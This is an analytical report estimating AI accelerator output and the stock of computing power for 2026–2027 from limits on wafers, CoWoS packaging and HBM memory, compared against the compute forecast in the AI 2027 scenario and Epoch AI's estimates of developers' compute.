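Samsung also said that the dies for HBM4E and the following generation, HBM5, are larger than earlier ones and need more wiring steps, so its output may grow more slowly than its spending. If a die were 20 percent larger than the 121 mm² assumed above, about 410 would fit on a wafer instead of 500, and each wafer would give about 17 percent less memory (arithmetic). The base dies are a smaller problem for the forecast because Samsung makes those for HBM4 on its own 4 nm process, which takes no wafers from TSMC.

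Samsung will spend 76.8 trillion won on its chip division in 2026, 62 percent more than in 2025, and plans another sharp increase for 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (2026). That budget also covers its contract chipmaking business, including a new factory in Texas, so the amount for HBM is unknown. Samsung expects the market to stay tight through 2028 because new plants take time to build, while SK Hynix predicts a longer shortage.

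### Micron

Micron publishes the clearest figures, but most of its spending comes too late to add to supply in 2027. In December 2025, it said it had agreed prices and volumes for all of its 2026 HBM, including HBM4. It raised its capital budget for the fiscal year to about $20 billion and moved the first wafers from its new Idaho plant forward to mid-2027, according to MarketBeat (2025). Management said it could not meet all customer demand.

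By the end of that fiscal year, in early September 2026, Micron had spent $27.4 billion, 37 percent more than it had planned nine months earlier. Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026) reports that the company expects to spend about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 and more in the second. Sanjay Mehrotra, Micron's chief executive, said that most of the increase over earlier plans was for construction and would mainly speed up the opening of clean rooms in late 2028 and afterwards.

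Micron's Idaho plant is due to start its first wafers in mid-2027. They must be processed, tested, stacked and approved by customers before November to go into 2027's chips, so the plant can add very little to that year's supply. Any growth in Micron's HBM output during the forecast period has to come from existing plants, either through newer DRAM processes or by taking wafers from other products.

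### Why suppliers might prefer ordinary DRAM

All three companies make HBM and ordinary DRAM with much the same equipment, so a wafer used for one is not available for the other. HBM was the more profitable product for most of the AI boom, but prices of ordinary DRAM rose so quickly in 2026 that it now seems to be the more profitable one. SK Hynix told investors that the HBM prices it had agreed for 2027 would significantly narrow the profitability gap between the two. Higher HBM prices would narrow the gap only if HBM is currently less profitable.

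By a rough calculation, a wafer of 12-layer HBM gives about 1,000 GB at the yields above, while the same 425 good dies sold unstacked would give 1,275 GB. If HBM sells for $18 per gigabyte, ordinary DRAM would bring in more revenue per wafer at any price above about $14 per gigabyte, before counting the cost of stacking. The real threshold is lower because ordinary dies need no room for the vertical connections, so more of them fit on a wafer.

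The suppliers have nevertheless kept putting HBM first. Samsung plans to prioritize HBM, server DRAM and solid-state drives, according to Mathur's *Samsung sees AI memory demand outstripping supply, raising cost concerns* (2026). TrendForce's *AI Wave & DRAM Deficits* attributes part of the server DRAM shortage to suppliers' preference for HBM. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Micron posts record earnings, signals upside for Samsung, SK hynix* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the AI memory boom has tightened the supply of conventional chips and raised their prices.

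Contracts probably explain this better than current margins do. SK Hynix and Samsung have already fixed their 2027 volumes, so high DRAM prices can hardly reduce the HBM they deliver that year, though they can discourage suppliers from adding more. Samsung has to take the wafers for any extra HBM from ordinary DRAM, which is selling at record prices. Long-term agreements also tie up part of the capacity that suppliers could otherwise shift. Samsung's agreements now extend beyond data centres to makers of phones, cars and networking equipment.

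If falling consumer demand weakens the ordinary DRAM market further, suppliers would have more reason to convert lines to HBM, although conversion takes time and special equipment. Price increases are slowing partly because phone and PC makers are buying less, and SK Hynix expects shipments of both phones and PCs to fall. Samsung's mobile and networks business lost 0.6 trillion won in the third quarter because of higher costs. According to Epoch AI, some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new lines and lithography machines.

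TrendForce expects total DRAM output, measured in bits, to grow 24 percent in 2027. HBM can grow faster than that only by taking a larger share of the total. If, for illustration, HBM made up a tenth of all DRAM bits in 2026 and grew 50 percent in 2027, ordinary DRAM could still grow 21 percent. That shift looks manageable in bits, but it would take a larger share of wafers than of bits because an HBM wafer yields fewer gigabytes than an ordinary DRAM wafer.

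### Three cases for HBM supply

The supply estimates start from the memory in chips sold in 2025. Epoch AI assigns two thirds of the memory in each quarter's chips to the quarter before the sale and one third to the quarter of the sale. Applying this split to its quarterly market figures gives $32.6 billion of HBM for the year, or about 1.8 billion GB at $18 per GB.

- The low case uses Micron's 40 percent for both years and treats growth in dollars as growth in gigabytes.
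- In the central case, supply grows in 2026 by a factor of 1.94, as the market did in dollars from 2024 to 2025. It then grows by a factor of 1.5 in 2027, between Micron's 1.4 and the 1.6 that SK Hynix was projecting when Dean wrote.
- The high case works backwards from chip sales in 2026. The sales trend points to about 29 million H100e, which would need 4.2 billion GB in the mix of TPUs and B300s. Supply then grows by a factor of 1.6 in 2027.

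| HBM for chips sold in the year (arithmetic) | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, billion GB | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 2026, million stacks of 36 GB | 70 | 98 | 117 |
| 2026, DRAM wafers per month, average | 210,000 | 290,000 | 350,000 |
| 2027, billion GB | 3.5 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 2027, million stacks of 36 GB | 99 | 147 | 187 |
| 2027, DRAM wafers per month, average | 300,000 | 440,000 | 560,000 |

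Only the growth rates of 1.4 and 1.6 come from the companies' own statements. The 2025 base, the price and the chip sales are outside estimates, and the wafer rows also depend on the assumed die size and yields. No row uses an analyst's estimate of HBM wafer capacity, though SemiAnalysis, for example, tracks wafer starts and capacity for the vertical connections at each supplier. Readers who have such an estimate can compare it with the wafer rows after converting year-end capacity to an average for the year.

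Chip sales already make the low case doubtful. If the world passed 40 million H100e by the end of September 2026, companies had sold about 20 million in nine months. Without any correction for unsold chips, those 20 million would have needed about 2.5 billion GB of memory, as much as the low case allows for the whole year.

### How many H100e the memory allows

The next table divides the supply by the memory that each mix needs per H100e.

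| Million H100e (arithmetic) | Forecast | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026: 3.3 million TPUs, the rest B300 | 25 | 17 | 24 | 29 |
| 2027: half Rubin, half B300, 16-bit count | 60 | 26 | 39 | 50 |
| 2027: all Rubin, 16-bit count | 60 | 34 | 51 | 65 |
| 2027: half Rubin, half B300, 8-bit count | 60 | 33 | 50 | 63 |
| 2027: 5.1 million TPUs, the rest Rubin, 8-bit count | 60 | 62 | 92 | 118 |

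For 2026, the high figure matches the sales trend by construction, so it is not evidence that the trend will hold. The central figure of 24 million is close to the forecast but below the 29 million that the trend implies. Either suppliers expanded faster than the central case assumes, or the formulas overestimate the memory each chip needs. For example, if CoWoS-L now yields 95 percent instead of 80, a B300 uses up 303 GB instead of 360.

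For 2027, the central cases on the 16-bit count fall 15 to 35 percent short of the forecast. The half-and-half mix does much worse than it did on packaging because the B300 uses so much memory. But HBM4's progress makes that mix less likely. The B300 uses HBM3E, and SK Hynix expects to ship more HBM4 than HBM3E from the fourth quarter of 2026, so most of the memory entering packages from then on will not fit a B300.

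The 8-bit count alone does not bring the forecast within the memory supply. If B300s provide half the H100e, memory supports only 50 million H100e in the central case, because those 12 million B300s take most of the supply. Memory supply comfortably covers the forecast only if Rubins and TPUs make up the whole year's output.

Nvidia can equip more chips from the same supply by putting less memory on each one. If every Rubin sold in 2027 had about 250 GB, like the version on the eight-GPU server board, the central supply would equip about 59 million H100e on the 16-bit count, almost exactly the forecast. With 192 GB, it would equip about 76 million. Both figures assume smaller stacks, since disabling a stack saves no memory. Having less memory would also make the chips less useful for some models, which H100e do not measure.

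### Testing growth of 1.65 times a year

Dean's figure for HBM growth, 1.65 times a year, comes from dividing a doubling of raw production by 1.2 for difficulty. He gave no unit for it, and the result depends on which unit is used.

His net growth rate, a factor of 1.65 a year, is about right in gigabytes. The estimates above imply growth by a factor of 1.6 in 2025, 1.9 in 2026 and 1.5 in 2027, which brings the 2027 total to about 4.7 times the 2024 level. His rate would bring it to 4.5 times. The low case gives 3.2 times and the high case 6.0. The 2025 factor assumes that the price rose from $15 to $18 per gigabyte. Without that rise it would be 1.9.

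Dean's two components are further off. Making 1.2 billion GB in 8-layer stacks took about 1.1 million DRAM wafers in 2024. The central case for 2027 takes about 5.3 million wafers for 12-layer stacks, so raw production grows by a factor of about 4.8 instead of his eight. Going from 8 to 12 layers reduces the gigabytes per wafer by only about 8 percent, while Dean allowed for a reduction by a factor of 1.7 over the three years. His factor is much closer to the fall in stacks per wafer, from 45 to 28, which is a factor of 1.6.

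Memory supply also has to grow to cover more memory per chip. In 2025, each H100-sized die sold used about 165 GB, including losses and memory in chips not yet sold. A Rubin uses about 207 GB per die on the same basis. The central supply for 2027 is enough for about 25.5 million H100-sized dies, so it would support the 25 million in Dean's table. Factories had already produced about 11 million dies' worth of chips in 2025, compared with the 9 million he expected, so reaching 25.5 million takes growth of only about 1.5 times a year. Like packaging, memory falls short of 60 million H100e on the 16-bit count because of Rubin's lower density.

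## What the leading developer's share would take

In AI 2027, one company runs a large part of the world's AI chips, so the forecast also depends on how much of each year's output that company can get. Dean forecasts that the leading developer will use an average of 1 million H100e in 2025, 4 million in 2026 and 15 million in the last quarter of 2027, and will end 2027 with 15 to 20 million. Calculating yearly additions requires first converting the averages to year-end figures.

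### From the path to yearly additions

Dean estimates the leader's share of world computing power during each training run in the scenario: 9 percent from July 2025 to February 2026 and 14 percent from April 2026 to March 2027. Multiplying his year-end stocks by those shares gives a rough path for the leader's computing power, starting from the 5 percent share he assigns to OpenAI at the end of 2024.

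| Million H100e | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World stock at year end (forecast) | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Leader's share (forecast) | 5% | 9% | 14% | 15–20% |
| Leader's use at year end (arithmetic) | 0.4 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 15–20 |
| Added in the year (arithmetic) | – | 1.2 | 4.0 | 9.4–14.4 |
| World output (forecast) | – | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Leader's part of output (arithmetic) | – | 11% | 16% | 16–24% |

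Dean estimates that OpenAI had 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024. Growing that by his factor of 3.4 a year gives nearly the same path, with 1.6 million at the end of 2025, 5.3 million at the end of 2026 and 18 million at the end of 2027.

To end 2027 with 20 percent of the stock, the leader needs 24 percent of the year's output, because it starts the year with a smaller share and has to make up the difference. If no chips retire, the relation is:

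Share of output = final share + (final share − starting share) × starting stock ÷ output

For 2027, the leader would need 20% + 6% × 40 ÷ 60 = 24% of the chips made that year. The share rises if chips take time to install. If they take a quarter, the chips that start running in 2027 were sold between October 2026 and September 2027. At Dean's rates, with output spread evenly within each year, the world makes about 51 million H100e in those twelve months, and the leader would need 28% of them.

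Renting chips that already exist reduces the leader's need for new ones. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI had built for itself and that Epoch AI estimates at about 280,000 H100e. The deal increased Anthropic's computing power without using any new wafers. The leader would therefore need the full 24 percent only if all its growth came from new chips.

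### Components for the 2027 addition

The table converts the compute the leader adds in 2027 into Rubins, using the same parameters as for the world total, including the 10 percent lag allowance for logic and the 1.15 correction for packaging and memory. The percentages are shares of the central supply estimates for 2027: 2.3 million 3 nm wafers, 1.57 million CoWoS wafers for accelerators and 147 million HBM stacks of 36 GB.

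| Leader's addition in 2027 (arithmetic) | 9.4 million H100e, 16-bit | 14.4 million H100e, 16-bit | 14.4 million H100e, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubins | 2.35 million | 3.6 million | 1.64 million |
| 3 nm wafers | 174,000 (8%) | 266,000 (12%) | 121,000 (5%) |
| CoWoS wafers | 281,000 (18%) | 431,000 (27%) | 196,000 (12%) |
| HBM stacks | 27 million (18%) | 41 million (28%) | 19 million (13%) |

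On the 16-bit count, the leading developer would take more than a quarter of the packaging and memory supply in the high case. That is more than its 24 percent share of forecast output because the central estimates of both supplies fall short of 60 million H100e. In the high case, the developer alone would need more CoWoS wafers than the 377,000 that served all of Nvidia's customers in 2025.

### How Epoch AI estimates each developer's compute

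Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five American developers at the end of 2025. The intervals are wide because only OpenAI has disclosed its total capacity.

| Developer | Million H100e (outside estimate) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Power capacity, disclosed by the company |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
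| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Power capacity, estimated by OpenAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Chip counts at the Colossus data centres |

The figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI add up to 3.5 million, which agrees with the estimate of under 4 million in Epoch AI's May 2026 essay. All five figures add up to 6.1 million, or between 38 and 51 percent of the chips running at the time, depending on how long installation takes.

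Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's computing capacity from its power capacity, which OpenAI disclosed as 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW by December 2025. Epoch assumes that each year's added power went to Nvidia chips in the proportions Nvidia was selling them half a quarter to two quarters earlier. It then divides the power by what each chip draws, including the chip's share of server and network power. An H100 draws about 1,450 W, so a megawatt runs about 690 H100e. A GB200, the rack version of the B200, draws about 2,090 W and counts as 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt runs about 1,210 H100e. OpenAI's mix of chips averages about 890 H100e per megawatt.

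The power estimate could be wrong because OpenAI's gigawatts might include cooling and other building loads, which Epoch AI considers 10 percent likely, and because the mix of chips is assumed. As a check, Epoch AI converted OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion at market rental prices and got 1.64 million H100e, close to the power estimate. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, with 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending. Dean's 460,000 is between them.

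Anthropic's figure is less reliable because its main input, 1.4 GW, comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors. About half of that power probably ran Amazon's Trainium2, which provides roughly 750 H100e per megawatt, against 980 for the Nvidia and Google chips in the rest of the fleet. By that power figure, Anthropic is about three quarters of OpenAI's size, but its reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

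For DeepMind, Epoch AI starts from the roughly 5 million H100e that Google owned, estimates that 69 percent were running, and assigns 46 percent of those to DeepMind. Google has said that about half its machine-learning capacity serves its cloud business, but the split within each half is largely guesswork. Epoch AI uses a similar method for Meta. According to its *AI Chip Users* (2026), each interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of many simulated estimates. Both intervals mostly reflect uncertainty about how the parent company divides its chips.

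Dean's path fits these numbers well. It implies that the leader would have 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, and OpenAI, the largest of the five by median estimate, had about 1.7 million. If OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.39 to 1.74 million at a constant percentage rate, it averaged about 0.9 million over the year, compared with Dean's 1 million. Dean also forecast that the leader would spend $16 billion on computing, almost exactly what OpenAI reportedly spent.

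### Where the path stands for 2026 and 2027

Epoch AI has no formal estimate of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing that year, more than the $40 billion that Dean forecast. Epoch AI infers from this that OpenAI's computing power will more than triple, to over 5.2 million H100e. It also cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 GW for OpenAI. If the added power runs GB300s, the rack version of the B300, at about 1,130 H100e per megawatt, that works out to 5.2 to 6.4 million H100e at the end of 2026, compared with 5.6 million on Dean's path.

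The same forecasts also gave Anthropic 5 to 6 GW, but newer reporting gives a lower figure. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* cites people familiar with Anthropic's plans who expect it to have more than 3.5 GW in 2026 and say it aims to double that in 2027. The outside forecast for OpenAI could also be too high.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity for 2027, and uses 12 GW as an illustration. This is similar to Dean's forecast that the leading developer will draw about 10 GW in December 2027. Whether 12 GW could power 15 to 20 million H100e depends on how much power the new chips use per H100e. OpenAI would start from 5.5 GW and 5.8 million H100e at the end of 2026, leaving 6.5 GW to fill with new chips.

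| To end 2027 with | H100e to add | Power available per H100e | Per Rubin, 16-bit | Per Rubin, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million H100e (arithmetic) | 9.2 million | 710 W | 2,800 W | 6,200 W |
| 20 million H100e (arithmetic) | 14.2 million | 460 W | 1,800 W | 4,000 W |

A GB300 draws about 2,200 W on the same basis. On the 16-bit count, 20 million would require Rubin to draw less power than the chip it replaces, which is unlikely for a chip with 62 percent more transistors. The low end, 15 million, would allow a moderate increase in power draw. On the 8-bit count, the power is enough for either total.

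Anthropic's planned 7 GW would not be enough for the forecast unless its chips improved very quickly. At the 865 H100e per megawatt that Epoch AI estimates for Anthropic's 2025 fleet, 3.5 GW would power 3 million H100e. The other 3.5 GW would have to supply 12 million more, which requires four times as many H100e per megawatt.

### Contracts for 2026 and 2027

Developers and their suppliers announce capacity in gigawatts or dollars, often spread over many years, and seldom say how many chips will arrive in a given year. Anthropic's contracts are the best documented because in October 2026 the company filed an S-1, the prospectus US companies publish before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists each deal and whether Anthropic can leave it, and OpenAI has published no such list.

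| Deal | Amount | Terms | Use for a 2027 chip count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Broadcom (Google TPUs) | about $161.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases, no exit except on default; some capacity in 2026, more from 2027 | Firm, but no yearly volume |
| Anthropic and Google (TPUs) | at least $114.5 billion to July 2033 | Minimum owed regardless of use | Firm, but no yearly volume |
| Anthropic and Amazon (including Trainium) | at least $110 billion to April 2036 | Minimum owed regardless of use | Firm, but no yearly volume |
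| Anthropic and SpaceXAI (Nvidia) | up to $120.5 billion into 2029 | Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027 | Full capacity due December 2026, cancellable |
| Anthropic and AMD | expected to exceed $20 billion | No fixed dollar commitment; first capacity in 2027 | Partly an option |
| OpenAI and TensorWave (AMD) | 457 MW over six years | First access in the first half of 2027, complete by early 2028 | Dated and sized |
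| OpenAI and Nvidia | 12 GW by 2030 | Announced by Nvidia's chief executive | Headline |
| OpenAI and Broadcom (custom chip) | 10 GW | Announced by the two companies in October 2025; deployment from the second half of 2026 to the end of 2029 | Headline, no yearly volume |

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026) covers a deal for which the prospectus sets no fixed sum, so the headline figure may exceed the commitment. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports the 457 MW agreement, and ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct* gives its dates and describes it as part of OpenAI's existing partnership with AMD. If an MI455X draws between 2.2 kW, like a GB300, and the 3.3 kW that Dean expected of Rubin, dividing 457 MW by that draw gives 140,000 to 210,000 chips. That is at most 6 percent of the number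 of Rubins in the high case above.

*OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) describes room for several times OpenAI's 2025 fleet, but somebody still has to buy the accelerators. Fakti's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations* dates the announcement of Nvidia's 12 GW to August 2026. If that figure covers all of OpenAI's computing and not just Nvidia's part, the 12 GW that Epoch AI used as an illustration for 2027 would arrive up to three years later. In the same article, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warns that several chipmakers are counting on the same orders from OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others. Adding up suppliers' announcements therefore counts some demand more than once.

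The totals for Anthropic vary for similar reasons:

- The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* counts deals since October 2025, and ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026) puts their capacity at 14.8 GW.
- IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* relays a Reuters report of at least $518 billion over ten years, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity.
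- Tom's Hardware gets $782 to $807 billion by adding minimums, caps and estimates from the prospectus.
- The Indian Express gives $895.4 billion through 2045.

None of these figures is for 2027. If Anthropic grows from 1.4 GW to 7 GW by the end of that year, at most 5.6 GW of the 14.8 GW will be running by then.

The figures for the Google and Broadcom deal also need careful reading. Anthropic (2026) announced "multiple gigawatts" of TPUs from 2027. Tom's Hardware put the new capacity at 3.5 GW, on top of 1 GW due in 2026, and noted that Anthropic's use of it depends on the company's continued commercial success. 22V Research (2026) reported that by September Broadcom was citing demand of 5 GW in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028. An extra 5 GW in 2027 would be more than Anthropic plans to add from all its suppliers. The 5 GW may be a running total, which would nearly match the 1 GW due in 2026 plus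 the 3.5 GW of new capacity, or Broadcom may ship chips in 2027 that start work in 2028.

Amazon's deal is easier to convert because Epoch AI estimates Trainium2's power use. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* describes it as "up to" 5 GW, but the part with a date is smaller. Epoch AI reports a target of 1 GW of Trainium running in 2026. The conversion takes three steps (arithmetic):

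1. At 871 W per chip, 1 GW runs 1.15 million Trainium2.
2. At 0.66 H100e per chip, they come to 0.75 million H100e.
3. With 28 packages per CoWoS wafer, four memory stacks per chip, a 97 percent packaging yield and the 1.15 correction, they need about 49,000 CoWoS wafers and 5.4 million HBM stacks.

If the gigawatt includes cooling and other building loads, the result falls to between 0.44 and 0.69 million H100e, using Epoch AI's ratios of 1.1 to 1.7. Amazon may also supply the newer Trainium3, which would change both the chip count and the rating. Even so, the gigawatt adds well under a million H100e, though it is about half the power of OpenAI's 2025 fleet.

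Developers' fleets also overlap. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI will have nearly 1.44 million GPUs by the end of 2026. SpaceXAI rents some of them to Anthropic and Google, so a tally by developer has to subtract those from SpaceXAI's total.

### The forecast's in-house inference chip

Besides Nvidia's accelerators, Dean gives the leading developer its own 3 nm inference chip in 2027, with 100 H100e on 60 H100-sized dies. Each chip has 17.8 TB of HBM, or 178 GB per H100e. An H100 has 80 GB, and a Rubin has 72 GB per H100e on the 16-bit count.

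A footnote describes 360 memory stacks of 24 GB each, or 8.6 TB, which is less than half the 17.8 TB. Two other parts of Dean's supplement support the larger figure. He loads a 5 TB model onto the chip and has 12.8 TB left, which adds up to 17.8 TB. He also puts the manufacturing cost at about $400,000, most of it for memory. At $15 to $18 per gigabyte, 17.8 TB costs $267,000 to $320,000, while 8.6 TB costs at most $156,000. The footnote probably understates the capacity per stack, since 360 stacks of 48 GB (12 layers of 4 GB) would give 17.3 TB.

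Dean forecasts that the leader will be using 10,000 of these chips by the last quarter of 2027. They would provide 1 million H100e, about 6 percent of the leader's computing power, and need 3.6 million HBM stacks. The table shows how larger fleets would affect the 14.4 million H100e addition, assuming the same losses as Rubin. The last column uses the central estimate of 2027 supply, 5.3 billion GB.

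| Leader's 2027 addition, 16-bit count (arithmetic) | HBM per H100e | HBM needed, billion GB | Share of world supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Rubin | 72 GB | 1.5 | 28% |
| 10,000 in-house chips, the rest Rubin | 79 GB | 1.6 | 31% |
| Half in-house chips, half Rubin | 125 GB | 2.6 | 49% |
| All in-house chips | 178 GB | 3.7 | 70% |

There is enough memory for the number of in-house chips Dean gives, but a fleet large enough to do most of the leading developer's work would use more than half of the world's supply. Each H100e of in-house chips uses as much memory as about 2.5 H100e of Rubins, so in a year when memory is the limit, building them reduces the world's total output of compute. Manufacturing faults could also waste more memory than they do with Rubin, because one faulty assembly could waste 360 memory stacks instead of eight.

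The in-house chip reads memory faster for its computing power, at 7.2 terabytes per second per H100e against 4.8 for Rubin on the 16-bit count, because it uses more stacks. Dean assumed 2 terabytes per second per stack, while Rubin's listed 19.2 terabytes per second comes to 2.4 per stack. A developer short of HBM would get more memory speed from the same number of stacks by buying Rubins. This could change if later HBM4E stacks run faster than Dean assumed.

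The chip is also much larger than anything TSMC plans to package in 2027. Its 60 dies would cover about 49,000 mm², or 69 percent of a wafer, while TSMC's largest package for that year is 9.5 reticles, about 8,200 mm². A developer could spread the same silicon and memory over many smaller packages without changing the memory per H100e. OpenAI's custom chip with Broadcom is the nearest real counterpart. In September 2026, Epoch AI still described it as upcoming.

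## Combining the three limits for 2026 and 2027

The scarcest of the three inputs, wafers, packaging and memory, caps the year's output. For a chosen product mix, in millions of H100e:

Output = the smallest of W ÷ w, P ÷ p and M ÷ m

W, P and M are the leading-edge wafers, CoWoS wafers and gigabytes of HBM available for AI accelerators in the year. The lowercase w, p and m are the amounts of each that the chip mix uses per million H100e, after adjusting for yields and applying the corrections from the check against shipped chips. When the mix contains several chips, w, p and m are averages weighted by each chip's share of H100e.

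For example, suppose every chip sold in 2027 is a Rubin, on the 16-bit count and with central supply:

- AI buyers get 86 percent of 2.3 million 3 nm wafers. Subtracting host processors, network chips and the production lag leaves 1.42 million for accelerators. At 16,800 wafers per million H100e, they support 84 million H100e.
- The 1.57 million CoWoS wafers, at 29,900 per million H100e, support 52 million.
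- The 5.3 billion GB of HBM, at 103.5 million GB per million H100e, support 51 million.

Memory therefore limits output to 51 million H100e. The table gives the same calculation for the other mixes, with the low, central and high cases in that order.

| Million H100e (arithmetic) | Wafers | Packaging | Memory | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026: 3.3 million TPUs, the rest B300 | not the limit | 24 / 28 / 31 | 17 / 24 / 29 | 17 / 24 / 29 |
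| 2027: all Rubin, 16-bit count | 63 / 84 / 106 | 47 / 52 / 63 | 34 / 51 / 65 | 34 / 51 / 63 |
| 2027: half Rubin, half B300, 16-bit count | not the limit | 44 / 49 / 59 | 26 / 39 / 50 | 26 / 39 / 50 |
| 2027: half Rubin, half B300, 8-bit count | not the limit | 59 / 66 / 79 | 33 / 50 / 63 | 33 / 50 / 63 |
| 2027: 5.1 million TPUs, the rest Rubin, 8-bit count | 120 or more | 89 / 101 / 123 | 62 / 92 / 118 | 62 / 92 / 118 |

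The rows with many B300s have no wafer figure because those chips are made on 5 nm lines, and there is no estimate of what share of 5 nm output AI buyers could get. In the central case for 2026, making them would take about 18 percent of TSMC's 5 nm output, roughly what the four big designers used in 2025.

The all-Rubin row on the 16-bit count is the main case below. It also covers a year split between Rubins and TPUs, because on that count a TPU v7 needs about as much packaging and memory per H100e as a Rubin.

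### Correcting memory with 2026 sales

Sales in the first nine months of 2026 have probably exceeded the low memory case for the whole year, and the sales trend of about 29 million H100e is above the central case of 24 million.

The 2027 memory limit also rises if supply grew faster than assumed, or if the chips need less memory and that saving also holds for Rubin. If memory supported 29 million H100e in 2026 and supply grows by a factor of 1.5, it will support 61 million in 2027. Packaging then becomes the limit, at 52 million.

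Applying a 15 percent margin to 29 million, to match the error in Epoch AI's Blackwell count, gives a range of 25 to 33 million for 2026. The 2027 memory limit becomes 49 million in the low case and 74 million in the high case, both above the packaging limits of 47 and 63 million. The stock calculation therefore uses low, central and high values of 25, 29 and 33 million for 2026 and 47, 52 and 63 million for 2027.

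### When parts become running chips

The supply figures above allow for the weeks between using a component and selling the chip, but not for installation, which takes about another quarter. A chip running on 31 December 2027 would therefore have to be sold by the end of September. TSMC would have to finish the chip's logic wafer by late July and start packaging by early August.

Those dates use the central lags of ten and eight weeks. Epoch AI gives ranges of 8 to 14 weeks for logic, 6 to 10 for packaging and 8 to 16 for memory. With a 16-week lag, the memory would have to be ready by about 10 June. New factory lines that open in the second half of 2027 can therefore add little to the computing power running at the end of that year.

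The installation lag excludes chips sold in the fourth quarter from the running total. If sales grow at a steady rate through 2027, about 20 million of Dean's 60 million H100e would be sold in the last quarter, so only about 80 million of his 100 million would be running. In this report's central case, the lag removes 16 million. A two-quarter lag would remove 30 million.

### The stock at the end of 2026 and 2027

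The next table adds the yearly results to the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and subtracts retired chips. Dean's column shows his forecast, except for the last quarter's lag and the retirements, which are calculated.

| Million H100e (arithmetic) | Low | Central | High | Dean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock, end of 2025 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Output, 2026 | 25 | 29 | 33 | 25 |
| Stock, end of 2026 | 45 | 49 | 53 | 40 |
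| Output, 2027 | 47 | 52 | 63 | 60 |
| Retired in 2026 and 2027 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Stock, end of 2027 | 90 | 99 | 114 | 100 |
| Of these, running | 75 | 83 | 94 | 80 |
| Stock reaches 100 million | early March 2028 | early January 2028 | late October 2027 | December 2027 |
| Running chips reach 100 million | early June 2028 | early April 2028 | late January 2028 | – |

In the central case, the stock at the end of 2027 is almost exactly the 100 million H100e that Dean forecast. Factories produce 8 million fewer than he forecast for that year, but companies sold more than he expected in 2025 and 2026, which makes up the difference. By the end of 2027 the stock grows by more than 5 million H100e a month, so an error of 10 million changes the date it reaches 100 million by only about two months.

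Without the memory correction, the formula would give 69, 93 and 110 million at the end of 2027. The low figure includes a 2026 output estimate that sales have already exceeded.

Retirements make little difference because, as Epoch AI points out, the last two years of shipments make up most of the stock when sales grow this fast. In the central case, chips sold in 2026 and 2027 are about 80 percent of the total. The 2 million retirements in the table are the chips sold before 2024, which would be at least four years old by the end of 2027. Epoch AI puts the typical life of a chip at three to six years. With a three-year life, owners would also retire the 2024 chips, and the central stock would fall to 94 million. With a six-year life, they would retire almost none.

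A simple extrapolation reaches 100 million H100e sooner than the central case. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* puts growth in total computing capacity at about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, 20 million H100e would grow to 100 million by early May 2027. At the slower rate since 2024, 2.5 times a year, it would get there in early October. The packaging limit delays the central case by about three months compared with the slower trend.

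### Which assumptions matter most

The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time from the central case for 2027, in which packaging limits output to 52 million H100e. The rows run from the largest effect to the smallest. Adding 47 million to any result gives the stock at the end of 2027.

| Assumption changed (all results are arithmetic) | Central value | New value | 2027 output, million H100e | Limit |
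|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin's H100e rating | 4.0 (16-bit) | 8.8 (8-bit), with 5.1 million TPUs | 101 | packaging |
| Rubin's packaging yield | 80% | 65% or 95% | 43 or 62 | packaging |
| Rubins per 3 nm wafer | 14.9 | half as many | 42 | wafers |
| Packaging outside TSMC | none | 0.48 million wafers | 61 | memory |
| HBM per Rubin | 288 GB | 384 GB or 192 GB | 46 or 52 | memory or packaging |
| Product mix | Rubins and TPUs | half B300 | 47 | memory |
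| Chinese chips | none | about 2 million H100e | 54 | – |
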